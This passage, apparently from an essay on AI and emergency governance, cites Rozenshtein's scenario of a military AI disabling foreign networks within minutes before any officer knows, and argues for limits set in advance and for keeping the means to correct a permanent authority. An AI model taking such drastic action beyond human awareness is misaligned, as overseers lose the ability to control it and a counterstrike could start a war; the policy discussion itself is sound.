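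Some attacks would be too fast for any panel to respond to. In another of Rozenshtein's scenarios, an American military AI detects an intrusion and disables foreign networks within three minutes, before any officer knows about it. A government may have to let software block such an attack automatically. But it doesn't have to let software strike back, which could start a war, and people could set that limit in advance.

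Strict limits on emergency authority are harder to reconcile with a slow danger than with a fast one. If a ban had to last for decades and a single lapse could be fatal, every opportunity to end it would also risk disaster. Supporters of a permanent authority can fairly point to that risk, but they would be asking people to give up their only means of correcting the authority if it was wrong.
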